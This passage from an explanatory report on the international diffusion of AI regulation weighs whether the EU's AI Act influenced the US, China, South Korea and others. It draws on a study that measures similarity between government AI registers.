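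Influence may have run the other way, from the United States to the European Union. Europeans concerned about competitiveness worried mainly about the United States and China. The US federal government still has only a voluntary accord with its leading developers, although Democrats hope to change this when they take over Congress in 2027 (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If fear of American competition helped to delay the EU's high-risk duties, then competition influenced a leader in regulation rather than a follower.

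European experience did reach governments in Asia in another form. In his speech in South Korea, Costa cited research estimating that European companies spend about 40 per cent of their technology budgets on compliance. He added that more than two thirds of the companies were unsure which duties applied to them. Figures like these could persuade a government that the EU's approach is unworkable. But they come from a survey of companies, and Costa, an AWS official, chose which ones to present, so a legislator would want to hear from regulators as well.

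### China's separate route

China regulated AI without waiting for the EU's law. Its agencies wrote binding rules for one kind of service at a time, and the country did not pass a single law like the EU's. Rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, took effect in March 2022. Rules for synthetic images, video and text followed in January 2023, and those for public generative AI services in August 2023, a year before the EU's Act entered into force.

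China's agencies could learn from their own earlier rules. The 2022 rules created a register in which companies had to file details of certain algorithms, and the later rules used the same register. This gave China experience with registration that no other large government had. The isolated governments in Volden, Ting and Carpenter's model learn in the same way, without results from abroad.

It can be hard to identify the leader, as with rules on labelling AI-made content. The EU proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021. China drafted its rules later but had them in force by January 2023, while the EU's duty began only in August 2026. China was therefore the follower in proposing rules but the leader in putting them into effect. The EU had written its basic rule before China had any results, but a researcher who went by the dates the rules took effect would count three and a half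 years of Chinese results as available to the EU.

### How the forecast of a Brussels effect has fared

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread through products and laws, and they expected China to copy more of it than the US federal government would. They were right that the US federal government would copy little. Their forecast has held up less well for China, which by the end of 2025 had extended its own series of rules without passing a general law on the European model.

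Elsewhere, the EU has had some influence on how governments draft AI laws. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil all chose to sort AI systems by risk. South Korea and Vietnam have passed their laws, but Brazil's bill borrowed from Europe at an early stage and then stalled for unrelated reasons. The number of countries borrowing from the EU's text is therefore a poor guide to how many have working AI regulation.

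The evidence on products is thinner. The theory predicts that companies will sell the European version everywhere when separate versions are expensive. Costa complained that companies have to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market, and if that is common, they are not doing what the theory predicts. But he was arguing for common standards, which gave him a reason to emphasise the differences. The strongest test will come when the high-risk duties apply, because companies have not yet had to build products that comply with them.

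A foreign AI law may also have less effect in a country that already has its own. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (ZDNet Korea), 이 and 남 (2026) report that people in South Korea's technology industry expected little additional impact at home when the EU's enforcement powers began, because South Korea's own act was fully in force. People in the industry still thought companies had to prepare for the European rules.

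### Similar rules at similar times

If two countries adopt similar rules within a year or so of each other, the similarity may suggest that the later one copied, but it doesn't prove it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* tested a version of this inference on the lists governments publish of their own AI systems.

In their study, Das and Guha compared which of 23 kinds of information each register had fields for, such as a system's purpose, its risks, or how people can appeal against its decisions. For each pair, they divided the number of items in both registers by the number in at least one. Two registers with ten items each, six of them shared, would score 6/14, or about 0.43.

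Pairs of registers adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs adopted further apart. Das and Guha tested whether this difference could be chance by repeatedly shuffling the adoption dates among the registers and recalculating it. They found no good evidence that registers adopted close together were more alike, because about 18 per cent of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large. The most similar pair was Chile's and Colombia's registers, but the next most similar was Mexico's and one covering Europe.

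The study compared only 16 registers, so it could have missed a modest effect. AI laws might also spread differently, because duties on powerful companies raise more opposition than a list of a government's own systems. Still, as with the registers, resemblance between AI laws is an unreliable sign of copying. Governments can arrive at similar rules because they face the same problem or use the same international vocabulary, and a government that copies another can change the text until the resemblance is weak.

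The UK and the EU, for example, both acted in 2026 to ban AI-made sexual images, in response to the same kind of abuse. Before deciding that one had influenced the other, Das and Guha would look for evidence of contact: a borrowed template, technical help, membership of the same professional network, or officials' own records of how they designed the rule. The dates alone can't show whether South Korea got the idea for its guidance year from watching Europe struggle with its standards, but officials' records could.
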